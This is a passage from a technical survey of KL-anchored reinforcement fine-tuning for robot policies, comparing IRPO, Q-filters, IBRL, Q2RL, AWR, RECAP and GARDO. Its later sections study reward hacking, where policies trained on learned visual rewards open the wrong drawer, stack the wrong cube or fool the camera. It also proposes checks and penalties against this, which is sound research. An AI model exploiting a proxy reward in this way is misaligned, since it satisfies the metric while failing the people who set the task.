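The reweighting formula for a single decision shows why this loosens the anchor. Each round multiplies a motion's probability by $e^{r/\alpha}$, up to normalisation. If the result becomes the next reference, then after $K$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\alpha}.$$

If the newly trained policy becomes the anchor after each round, $K$ rounds with a KL weight of $\alpha$ produce the same policy that one round with a weight of $\alpha/K$ would produce. At a weight of 0.5, the first round raises a 20% success rate to 65%, and the second raises it to 93%. Each round requires a smaller change than a single round at the lower weight would, so the search stays close to a policy that works. A motion with zero probability under the original anchor stays at zero.

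A moving reference also stops penalising a correction once the robot has made it. For the grasp that is 4 cm off with a spread of 1 cm, the divergence from a frozen reference stays at 8 nats for as long as the robot grasps correctly. If the reference instead trails the policy by 1 cm, the divergence is 0.5 nats while the grasp is moving and falls to zero once the grasp settles and the reference catches up.

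In Gong and colleagues' comparison, the moving average did slightly better than annealing on all four tasks, but on most of them the difference was smaller than the spread between seeds. It still did worse than the fixed weight on attitude control, so a moving reference can also loosen the anchor too much.

### Recording better demonstrations and cloning again

Gong and colleagues' own method, IRPO (iterative regularised policy optimisation), replaces the demonstrations as well as the reference. Each round has four steps:

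1. Clone a policy from the current demonstrations.
2. Improve it with PPO and a KL penalty for departing from the clone.
3. Record new demonstrations with the improved policy.
4. Add recordings for targets that had none, and replace old recordings where the new ones are better.

For HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have no separate targets, the new recordings replace the old ones. For the other tasks, a recording counts as better if it is shorter. On attitude control, the first round increased the number of demonstrations from 10,184 to 24,924 and reduced their average length from 282 steps to 125.

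IRPO had the best result on every task in the table, but the table overstates its advantage on two of them. On Reach, a constant weight of 0.01 did better in a single round, and on HalfCheetah, the lowest constant weights came within one spread of IRPO's return. The gains on Hopper and attitude control are more convincing, because no constant weight in the sweep came close to IRPO's results. A very loose anchor also made training worse on these two tasks. Replacing the demonstrations therefore seems most useful when loosening the anchor would hurt training.

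Starting again from a clone gave better final results than continuing to train the improved policy and using it as the next reference, even though the robot initially lost some progress. On attitude control, the second round ended at 54% success, but the clone that began the third round succeeded only 42% of the time. Gong and colleagues attribute the better final results to primacy bias, a tendency of networks to overfit their early experience and then learn less from later experience. With a fresh network, that early experience comes from good demonstrations.

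They also prove that the gap between the policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/(k+1)$ after $k$ rounds, apart from a term for errors in the estimated values. The proof covers the alternative without fresh cloning. The bound is very loose, since with a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards of at most 1 per step, it exceeds the largest possible return for about the first 400 rounds.

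The most useful result for choosing a KL weight is a grid of attitude-control success rates, in percent, for different weights in each round. The top row shows the clone before practice, and the best result in each round is in bold.

| KL weight | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no practice | 17 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| 1 | 16 | 45 | 49 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 22 | **54** | **68** | **72** |
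| 0.01 | 36 | 51 | 62 | 61 |
| 0.001 | **38** | 48 | 57 | 66 |
| 0.0001 | 27 | 46 | 56 | 59 |
| 0 | 26 | 48 | 44 | 56 |

After the first round, the best weight was always 0.1. Annealing lowers the weight because the learner improves while the reference stays the same. Here the reference improved too, so a tighter anchor became worthwhile. Better demonstrations also reduced the harm from a poorly chosen weight. A weight of 1 gave less than half the best success rate in the first round, but 72% of it by the fourth. The third and fourth rounds used a larger network, so better demonstrations may not explain all of the later improvement.

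How the engineer selects new demonstrations matters as much as the weight. When Gong and colleagues kept the shorter recordings, the second round reached 54%, compared with 42% when they selected for smoothness and 43% when they used no selection rule. But choosing shorter recordings made the aircraft's flight much jerkier. Its roughness score rose from 11 for the first-round policy to 41, but only to 13 when they selected for smoothness. The original demonstrations scored 2. In each round the policy copies the selected recordings, so a quality that wasn't used to select them can get worse.

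The cycle also works with human data. The team extracted 613 target-reaching demonstrations from 18 recordings of people flying freely. The first round reached 29% success and the second 36%. By then there were 21,014 demonstrations in total, and the robot's own recordings vastly outnumbered the human ones.

After the first replacement, the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy can move from the original human behaviour. Small changes add up, as they do with repeated trust-region updates. Four rounds of 2 nats each in the same direction leave a Gaussian policy of fixed spread 32 nats from the first clone. Moving this far can let the robot remove a fault that all its operators shared, but it also weakens any protection that closeness to human behaviour gives against a flawed reward. Engineers who replace the reference should therefore keep the first clone and keep measuring the policy's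 divergence from it.

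## Can the anchor be kept only where the demonstrator is right?

A schedule changes the anchor's weight for the whole task. But an operator may grasp well and insert badly, so a weight that suits the grasp is too high for the insertion. Several methods compare actions state by state and keep the anchor only where the demonstrator's action has the higher estimated value.

### The Q-filter

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. To let the policy improve beyond the demonstrations, they added a switch called the Q-filter to the imitation loss:

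$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\mu(s_i)-a_i\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\mu(s_i))\big].$$

The last factor is 1 where the critic rates the demonstrated action $a_i$ above the policy's own action $\mu(s_i)$, and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose that in one state near the port, the expected return depends on the speed $a$ as $0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and the critic estimates it accurately. The operators moved at 0.5, which gives a return of 0.475. If the policy moves at 0.8, its return is higher, at 0.58, so the filter turns off the imitation loss and the policy can go on to the best speed, 1. Without the filter, a BC weight of 0.1 would hold it at 0.92, assuming the robot and the operators spend equal shares of their time in this state. If the policy instead moves at 1.8 and often jams the connector, its return is only 0.28, so the filter keeps the imitation loss on, which pulls the policy back towards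 the operators' speed.

Now suppose the critic overestimates the return at 1.8 by 0.25. Its estimate, 0.53, exceeds 0.475, so the filter switches off the imitation loss where it is needed. The critic's estimate for the demonstrated speed is probably more accurate, because its training data includes the demonstrations.

Such overestimates arise easily. Suppose there are ten untested actions, each 0.1 worse than the demonstrated one, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic then has an 82% chance of rating at least one of them above the demonstrated action. If it does, the policy moves towards that action, and the filter removes the loss that would have opposed this.

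With the filter, Nair and colleagues' policy stacked three blocks with 99% success, compared with 1% for cloning alone, and it learned more slowly when they removed the filter. But on taller stacks the filter's effect was inconsistent. They suggest that demonstrations mattered less there because the policy was rewarded for each placed block, but they also had only one or two training runs per method.

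The filter was more clearly useful when the demonstrations were dangerous. *SCAPE* (Kim, Niekum and Deshpande, 2021) trained a simulated gripper to move a fragile block, using 25 demonstrations that closed the gripper fully, regardless of breakage. The policy kept breaking the block during practice without the filter, but learned to grip more gently when the filter was added. This depended on the reward's penalty for force, without which the critic would not have learned to rate a gentle grip higher.

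Kim and colleagues also found that switching the loss on and off made the gradients oscillate. They therefore replaced the demonstrations with the robot's own past experience once its success rate reached 65%. In every comparison in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse than gradually lowering the imitation weight. The paper attributes this to the abrupt switching and the critic's early errors, which weakened the demonstrations' guidance when the policy most needed it.

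One remedy, used in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), is to keep the imitation loss unless the critic rates the policy's action better than the demonstrator's by more than a set margin, expressed as a fraction. In the speed example, a margin of 20% keeps the loss on despite the overestimate of 0.53. But it also keeps the loss on at a speed of 0.8, which really is better than the operators' speed, so the margin partly restores the ceiling on performance.

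*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) replaces the switch with a continuous weight. It trains several critics and measures uncertainty by the spread of their estimates. Suppose the weight is the probability that the demonstrated action is better, and the estimates have a spread of 0.15 for the policy's action and 0.02 for the demonstrated one. In the overestimation example, the loss then has a weight of 36% instead of zero. If the spread is 0.02 for both actions, the weight is only 3%. The method therefore helps when the critics' estimates for a bad action differ, but not when they all have the same error.

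### Choosing between two proposals

An engineer can also leave the cloned policy untouched and decide at each step whether to use it. In IBRL, the method that Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) propose in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, the cloned policy and the policy in training each propose an action. The robot executes the one with the higher estimated value:

$$a = \underset{a'\in\{a_{BC},\,a_{RL}\}}{\arg\max}\; Q(s,a').$$

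The critic's training target assumes that the robot will make the same choice at the next step. IBRL has no imitation weight to tune, and only the critic's estimates determine how far the policy in training can move from the clone.

If the critic overestimates a bad action, the robot executes it, fails, and collects the data needed to correct the estimate. But if the critic underestimates the best action, the robot may keep executing the clone's action and never discover the error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and offer a version that chooses randomly between the two proposals, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. This version worked better when the policy received object positions instead of images.

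They tested IBRL on three real-robot tasks, with 10 to 30 demonstrations per task and 20 evaluation trials:

- On lifting a foam block, the clone failed every trial when the block started at the edge of the camera's view. IBRL succeeded in 95%.
- On opening a drawer, IBRL also reached 95%.
- On hanging a cloth on a hook, two hours of training raised success from the clone's 65% to 85%.

The cloth result is a difference of four trials, so chance could explain it. But two other reinforcement-learning methods performed worse than the clone on this task after the same amount of practice. One of them used an imitation loss with a softened Q-filter, which suggests that a separate clone can preserve a skill better than a filtered loss does.

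IBRL depends on storing the demonstrations in the practice data, because its critic starts with random estimates. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, avoid this with a method called Q2RL, which extracts a value function from the clone itself. They assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often, so that $\pi_{BC}(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Taking the logarithm, and using the fact that the average of $Q$ over the clone's actions is $V$, gives

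$$\hat Q_{BC}(s,a) = V_{BC}(s) + \alpha\log\pi_{BC}(a\mid s) + \alpha H(s).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a temperature instead of a KL weight, and $H(s)$ is the entropy of the clone's action distribution, which measures how random the clone's actions are. The researchers estimate $V_{BC}$, the clone's expected return, by running the clone for a few episodes.

The assumption is doubtful for imperfect demonstrators, because it treats common actions as good ones. For a Gaussian clone with one action dimension, the formula becomes

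$$\hat Q_{BC}(s,a) = V_{BC}(s) + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If every operator moves slowly, the slow speed gets the highest rating. The paper sets $\alpha = 1$, so an action two standard deviations from the average is rated 2 lower than the average action. If success earns a reward of 1, this penalty is larger than the difference in reward between success and failure.

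Q2RL limits the damage by keeping two value functions. It rates the clone's proposed action with a frozen $\hat Q_{BC}$ and the RL policy's with $Q_{RL}$, which starts as a copy of $\hat Q_{BC}$ but keeps learning from practice. The robot executes the action with the higher rating. If faster motions succeed, their $Q_{RL}$ rating can rise above the clone's frozen one. In simulation, rating both actions with a single function reduced performance substantially, but starting $Q_{RL}$ from random values made little difference.

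Dodeja and colleagues trained a real robot arm on three tasks, starting from policies cloned from 50 to 100 demonstrations each. Most runs took one to two hours, and none took more than two and a half. A person signalled success and reset the scene. The table compares success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Q2RL, relative to the clone | IBRL with stored demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 1.4 times, reaching 100% | About the same as Q2RL |
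| Assemble a plumbing pipe | 3.75 times | No successes |
| Put two parts in a tray, with the bins rearranged | 2 times | No successes |

Without stored demonstrations, IBRL failed on the peg task too. All the results come from the best saved version of each policy, so they probably look somewhat better than those of a typical run.

On the pipe task, the trained robot mostly used the clone to grasp and align the pipe, then switched to its newly learned actions for the insertion. A single anchor weight cannot divide the task this way. However, Q2RL also adds an ordinary imitation loss when it trains the new policy. The researchers say this loss sometimes prevents perfect success but keeps the robot's motions smooth and safe. During IBRL training, the arm twice pressed so hard on the peg board that it shut down, which never happened with Q2RL.

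### Weighting and labelling recorded actions

Q-filters and run-time selection both need value estimates for actions the robot may never have tried. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) avoids this by rating only recorded actions. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ now includes practice as well as demonstrations, and $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage. This is behaviour cloning with unequal weights. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an action with an advantage of 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −0.1 counts 0.37 times as much. AWR approximates the reweighting formula for the KL penalty, with the policy that produced the data as the reference. It therefore keeps the anchor in every state but shifts the policy towards the better recorded actions.

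AWR did poorly when Dong and colleagues compared ways to learn from repeated batches of practice. It started with a stronger policy than selecting among sampled actions on nearly all six simulated tasks, but it did not improve over later rounds, while selecting among sampled actions did. Dong and colleagues suggest that AWR adapts poorly when new practice data changes the mix of recorded actions.

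Physical Intelligence addressed a different weakness in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. AWR learns little from poor actions because it gives them so little weight. The company's method, RECAP, instead trains on all the data and tells the VLA which actions were good:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each episode as a success or failure. Operators sometimes take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success.
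3. A program labels each recorded action according to its estimated advantage.
4. The VLA learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the input is set to "good".

Suppose that 80% of the recorded actions in a state are slow and 20% are fast, and that the program labels 10% of the slow ones and 70% of the fast ones as good. Then 64% of the actions labelled good are fast, so a VLA that has learned the data exactly moves fast 64% of the time when given the "good" label, compared with 20% without it.

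This method still anchors the policy, and the labels determine how tightly. If a fraction $q$ of the recorded actions in a state are labelled good, the "good" policy's KL divergence from the recorded behaviour in that state is at most $\log(1/q)$. In the example $q$ is 22%, so the limit is 1.5 nats. Labelling fewer actions as good loosens the anchor, and each new round of data changes the behaviour the policy is anchored to.

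The value function in RECAP learns from outcomes that occurred rather than from the highest estimate among possible next actions, so it is less prone to the overestimation that undermines a Q-filter. The company acknowledges that a critic trained on those estimates could in principle find better policies, but reports that its own choice was simple and highly reliable.

Luck can still distort the labels. In the earlier plug example, slow insertion always returns 0.6, shoving returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the recorded behaviour averages 0.55. If each attempt's advantage is its own return minus that average, a slow insertion has an advantage of 0.05 and a lucky shove 0.45. With a threshold of 0.1 for "good", only lucky shoves qualify. The trained policy then always shoves and averages 0.5, which is worse than the recorded behaviour.

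RECAP more than doubled throughput (tasks completed per unit of time) on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and they also assembled boxes for use in a factory. These gains came from practice, labels and human corrections together. The earlier laundry-folding comparison, in which AWR and PPO fell far short of RECAP, is better evidence that the labels help.

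### When the reward is a proxy

State-by-state methods avoid choosing a single weight, but they rely on a value estimate instead. If training uses a proxy reward, even a perfectly accurate critic estimates the wrong quantity. Suppose a video model gives full reward whenever a connector appears to be in the port. The critic then assigns a higher value to holding the connector in front of the port than to the operator's slow insertion. A Q-filter switches off the imitation loss in that state, IBRL executes the false insertion, and RECAP labels it as good. A constant KL penalty would still penalize the change.

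Success was similarly misleading in Q2RL's experiments on a simulated door. WSRL, a competing method without Q2RL's tie to a cloned policy, opened the door more often. But videos showed that WSRL had learned to exploit the simulator with motions a real robot could not perform, while Q2RL stayed closer to human behaviour.

An anchor could instead depend on how trustworthy the reward is. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models that generate images. In each batch, it applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the most uncertain rewards, measuring uncertainty by comparing the proxy reward with two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the proxy but only 40% and 50% on the other two, its uncertainty is $0.95 - 0.45 = 0.50$. GARDO also resets the reference model periodically and gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest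 of their group.

The next table shows results for GenEval, a proxy that checks details such as the number of objects in an image. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training or in the uncertainty measure.

| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 |
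| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached the same proxy score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. The uniform penalty protected image quality better but gave a lower proxy score. The reference resets and the diversity term also differ between the rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of penalising only uncertain images.

For the plug robot, the same approach would need extra reward models whose errors differ from the proxy's. If two video models both scored a connector held in front of the port as inserted, their scores would match and the penalty would not apply. A force sensor in the gripper would be a more useful second check, because it measures force, which the camera cannot.

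## Does a tighter anchor prevent reward exploitation?

People who argue that an anchor protects against a flawed reward assume that the reward is roughly right near the base policy's behaviour. This is plausible for language models, because developers usually fit the reward model to people's comparisons of the initial model's answers. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that even there, a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

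Robotics groups often use general-purpose visual rewards trained on videos of many other robots, rather than rewards fitted to the base policy's own behaviour. Those videos may not show the base policy's typical failures. If so, staying close to the base policy doesn't keep the robot in situations where the reward is accurate.

### Errors in visual rewards

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained visual rewards on videos from 24 sources, using only successful or demonstrated episodes. They labelled each frame with the fraction of the episode that had elapsed. A frame halfway through a video therefore counts as 50% progress, even if the operator spent the first half searching for the port.

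On held-out videos, the progress estimates were off by 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames were spread evenly over the episodes, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27. PPO with these estimates as the reward still raised the average success rate of an imitation-learned policy on simulated tasks. A rough reward can evidently improve a policy, so a rising success rate is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

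RoboReward-8B, a widely used visual reward, scores a video from 1 to 5 against an instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for 2,390 videos of real robots without changing their meaning. On 3% to 11% of the videos, depending on the kind of rewording, RoboReward-8B gave a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. General-purpose vision-language models did this more often, in one case on 61% of videos. An anchor can't reduce this error, because the robot's behaviour is the same under both wordings.

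Both rewards also give high scores to robots that perform the right action on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts at opening a cabinet's middle drawer, with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Robometer gave an average of 0.60 to failed attempts that had opened the top drawer and 0.75 to those that had opened the middle one. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the averages fell below 0.02. Robometer can therefore detect that a robot has opened a drawer, but it doesn't reliably identify which drawer the instruction meant, and RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

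### Success and exploitation can rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues tested how this error affects training. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the partly open upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The base policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, and PPO fine-tuned its action-generating network over 5,040 practice episodes. The reward model stayed frozen.

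The base policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points. Most of the 95% intervals extend three to five points either way.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
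| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer's success probability made both successes and wrong-object failures more common in all five runs. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought that all three learned rewards worked. The published recipe adds a penalty for each step and ends the episode once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes passed that threshold, so the recipe also rewards wrong-object failures.

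The exploit also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm without further training, using 120 trials per condition. The base policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained on true completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. Chance could easily explain the difference in success between the two rewards, but it doesn't plausibly explain the difference in wrong-drawer failures.

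These runs don't directly test a tight anchor, because training used PPO's clipping and a target for the size of each update but no penalty for distance from the base policy. However, the cause of the exploitation suggests how such a penalty would have changed the result.

### Why a KL penalty treats exploits differently

Robometer barely distinguished successes from wrong-object failures, despite its high overall accuracy. On the base policy's attempts, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because 83% of the failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer gave those low scores.

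Average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. Under the reweighting formula for a KL penalty, weak optimisation makes an outcome more common when its average reward exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both meet this condition. In a related study that started from a different base policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same test episodes before and after training. Across five runs, 189 failures of other kinds had become wrong-object failures and 302 had become successes.

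The next table applies the formula to these averages, as if every outcome of a given kind earned the same score. It also includes an invented exploit, a motion that fools the camera and earns a perfect score of 1. The base policy makes this motion once in a million attempts.

| KL weight | Success | Wrong drawer | Fooling the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17% | 14% | 0.0001% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 18% | 0.0002% |
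| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 33% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 99.7% |

A KL weight of 0.1 almost completely suppresses the camera exploit, while success still more than triples. The exploit overtakes success only at weights below about 0.03. But opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even at a weight of 1. A higher weight slows this increase, but it also slows the increase in success.

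A cube-stacking task shows why a policy's distance from the base policy doesn't indicate whether it learned the right behavior. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. The base policy stacked the correct cube in 19% of attempts and the wrong one in 20%, so a policy that always stacks the wrong cube is about as close to the base policy as one that always stacks the right cube.

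The base policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, training with the same reward eliminated wrong stacks. It also eliminated them in the original arrangement when some episodes had a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished from the target more reliably. The researchers had predicted all three results before training, and success exceeded 80% in the two cases without wrong stacks.

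### Distance during training

Luo and colleagues also measured how far the drawer policies had moved from their starting point. The table gives averages over five runs from the second base policy, which had some earlier training on learned rewards. The changes are in percentage points.

| Training rounds | KL per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
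| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint. Stopping after 10 rounds would have avoided 3.1 points of that increase but given up 7.3 points of the gain in success. These checkpoints come from the same training runs, so they don't show exactly what different KL weights would have done, but they support the view that limiting the policy's distance from the anchor slows both improvement and exploitation.

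The distance also didn't show which policies had learned the exploit. Starting from the first base policy, eight runs trained with Robometer ended at a distance of 2.46 nats per decision, and eight trained with true completion ended at 2.33. Wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points in the Robometer runs and by 1.9 in the others.

The exploit requires little divergence. Changing the proportions of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures as much as Robometer training did takes only about 0.1 nats per episode. The trained policies diverged by about 2.5 nats at each of 75 decisions, or roughly 185 nats per episode. This figure counts every denoising step, so it may overstate the divergence between the final actions. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary training would be far too loose to rule out this exploit.

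Luo and colleagues did use a KL penalty in a more restricted experiment. They froze a diffusion policy and trained a small selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, much as in latent steering. In two runs, they used GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.04, which pulled the selector towards choosing all 24 sequences equally often. The next table combines the 128 test episodes from these runs.

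| Selector | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal choice among the 24 sequences | 17% | 17% |
| Trained on Robometer | 6% | 84% |
| Trained on true completion | 88% | 1% |

The penalty was weak relative to the rewards. The divergence from a uniform choice among 24 options can't exceed 3.2 nats, so the penalty never exceeded 0.13, while GRPO rescales the differences between rewards to a typical size of about 1. A larger weight would have kept the selector closer to uniform. Even so, the result shows that restricting a robot to actions its base policy can produce gives little protection when that policy already commits the exploit. Success fell because the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, most of which opened the wrong drawer.

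### A check before training

Because the prediction depends only on the base policy's behaviour and the reward, engineers can test a reward before using it:

1. Run the base policy on the test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

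On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average over all attempts. On the stacking task, it mainly replaces a correct stack, so it is compared with successes. The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos by hand.

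Subtracting Robometer's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under the correct instruction didn't fix the reward. The difference ranked failed attempts that opened the top drawer above successful ones that opened the middle drawer, because Robometer scored the successful attempts higher under the top-drawer instruction than under the correct one, while the failed attempts scored about the same under both.

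Changing the images did work. After each simulated attempt, the team put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the video again, and scored the new version. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the drawer appeared untouched. On the drawer task, training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as with true completion. On the stacking arrangement that Robometer training had exploited, training with the new reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

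A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. It failed badly because the arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the base policy's 88 successful attempts, so nearly all of them earned no reward. Restoring the objects' positions avoids this problem but requires a simulator. The resulting policies can still run on a real robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

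### Measuring distance by the states a robot reaches

A different kind of anchor might give better protection. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the penalty should compare the states the two policies reach as well as their actions. They use the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\right].$$

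Suppose a robot in a good state has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a bad state, where it stays. Suppose also that the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, and that training raises the chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the action distributions before and after training is only 0.004 nats in the good state and zero in the bad one. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the bad state rises from a half to two-thirds.

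Laidlaw and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that penalising the average difference between action distributions can't guarantee that a higher penalised proxy reward means a higher true reward. For any such penalty, and any correlation below 1 between the two rewards under the base policy, they construct a task where the guarantee fails. The episodes in these tasks are effectively longer when the penalty is tighter. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier ceiling on losses, which used the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per step.

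They also propose replacing KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The χ² divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy switches completely to something the base policy does 14% of the time, the KL divergence is 2 nats and the χ² divergence is 6. If it switches to something the base policy does one time in a million, the KL divergence is only 14 nats, but the χ² divergence is about a million.

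The χ² penalty has a guarantee. Let $r > 0$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions of the base policy, and let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_R$ be their standard deviations there. If $J_P$ and $J$ are the average proxy and true rewards per step, with later steps discounted, then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

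The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't predict then has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift that part's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond this must come from an increase in the true reward.

For example, with $r = 0.9$ and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a gain of at least 0.4 standard deviations in the true reward. If $r$ is only 0.5, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

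The guarantee requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. It also requires an estimate of $r$, which requires some measurements of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that even when these requirements are met, for any correlation between 0 and 1 there are tasks where a policy better than the base policy exists but the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. On those tasks, maximising the right-hand side would keep the robot at the base policy.

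For the drawer robot, the guarantee depends heavily on how we define the true reward. If each attempt is a single decision and only success matters, the average scores given earlier imply a correlation of at most about 0.70. If the true reward instead penalizes opening the wrong drawer as much as it rewards success, the correlation is at most 0.12, and the guarantee is practically worthless. Laidlaw and colleagues call a result reward hacking only when the true reward falls below the base policy's. The drawer policies trained on Robometer wouldn't meet that definition if only success counts.

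The χ² penalty also can't distinguish the drawer policy trained with Robometer from the one trained on true completion. When computed only from the proportions of the three outcomes, the square root of the χ² divergence is 0.46 for the Robometer policy and 0.39 for the other. Both policies mainly do more of something the base policy already did often.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, none of which involves robot manipulation. The proxy for traffic control was average speed, which a policy could raise by blocking highway on-ramps. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the proxy for blood glucose control prioritized cheap insulin. They also fine-tuned a language model on a weak reward model, with a stronger one as the true reward. In the fifth environment, a simulated robot that watered tomatoes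 could stand in a sprinkler, which made all the plants appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with higher values better. Traffic and glucose results are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
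| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL between states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as above | 6.86 |
| χ² between states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

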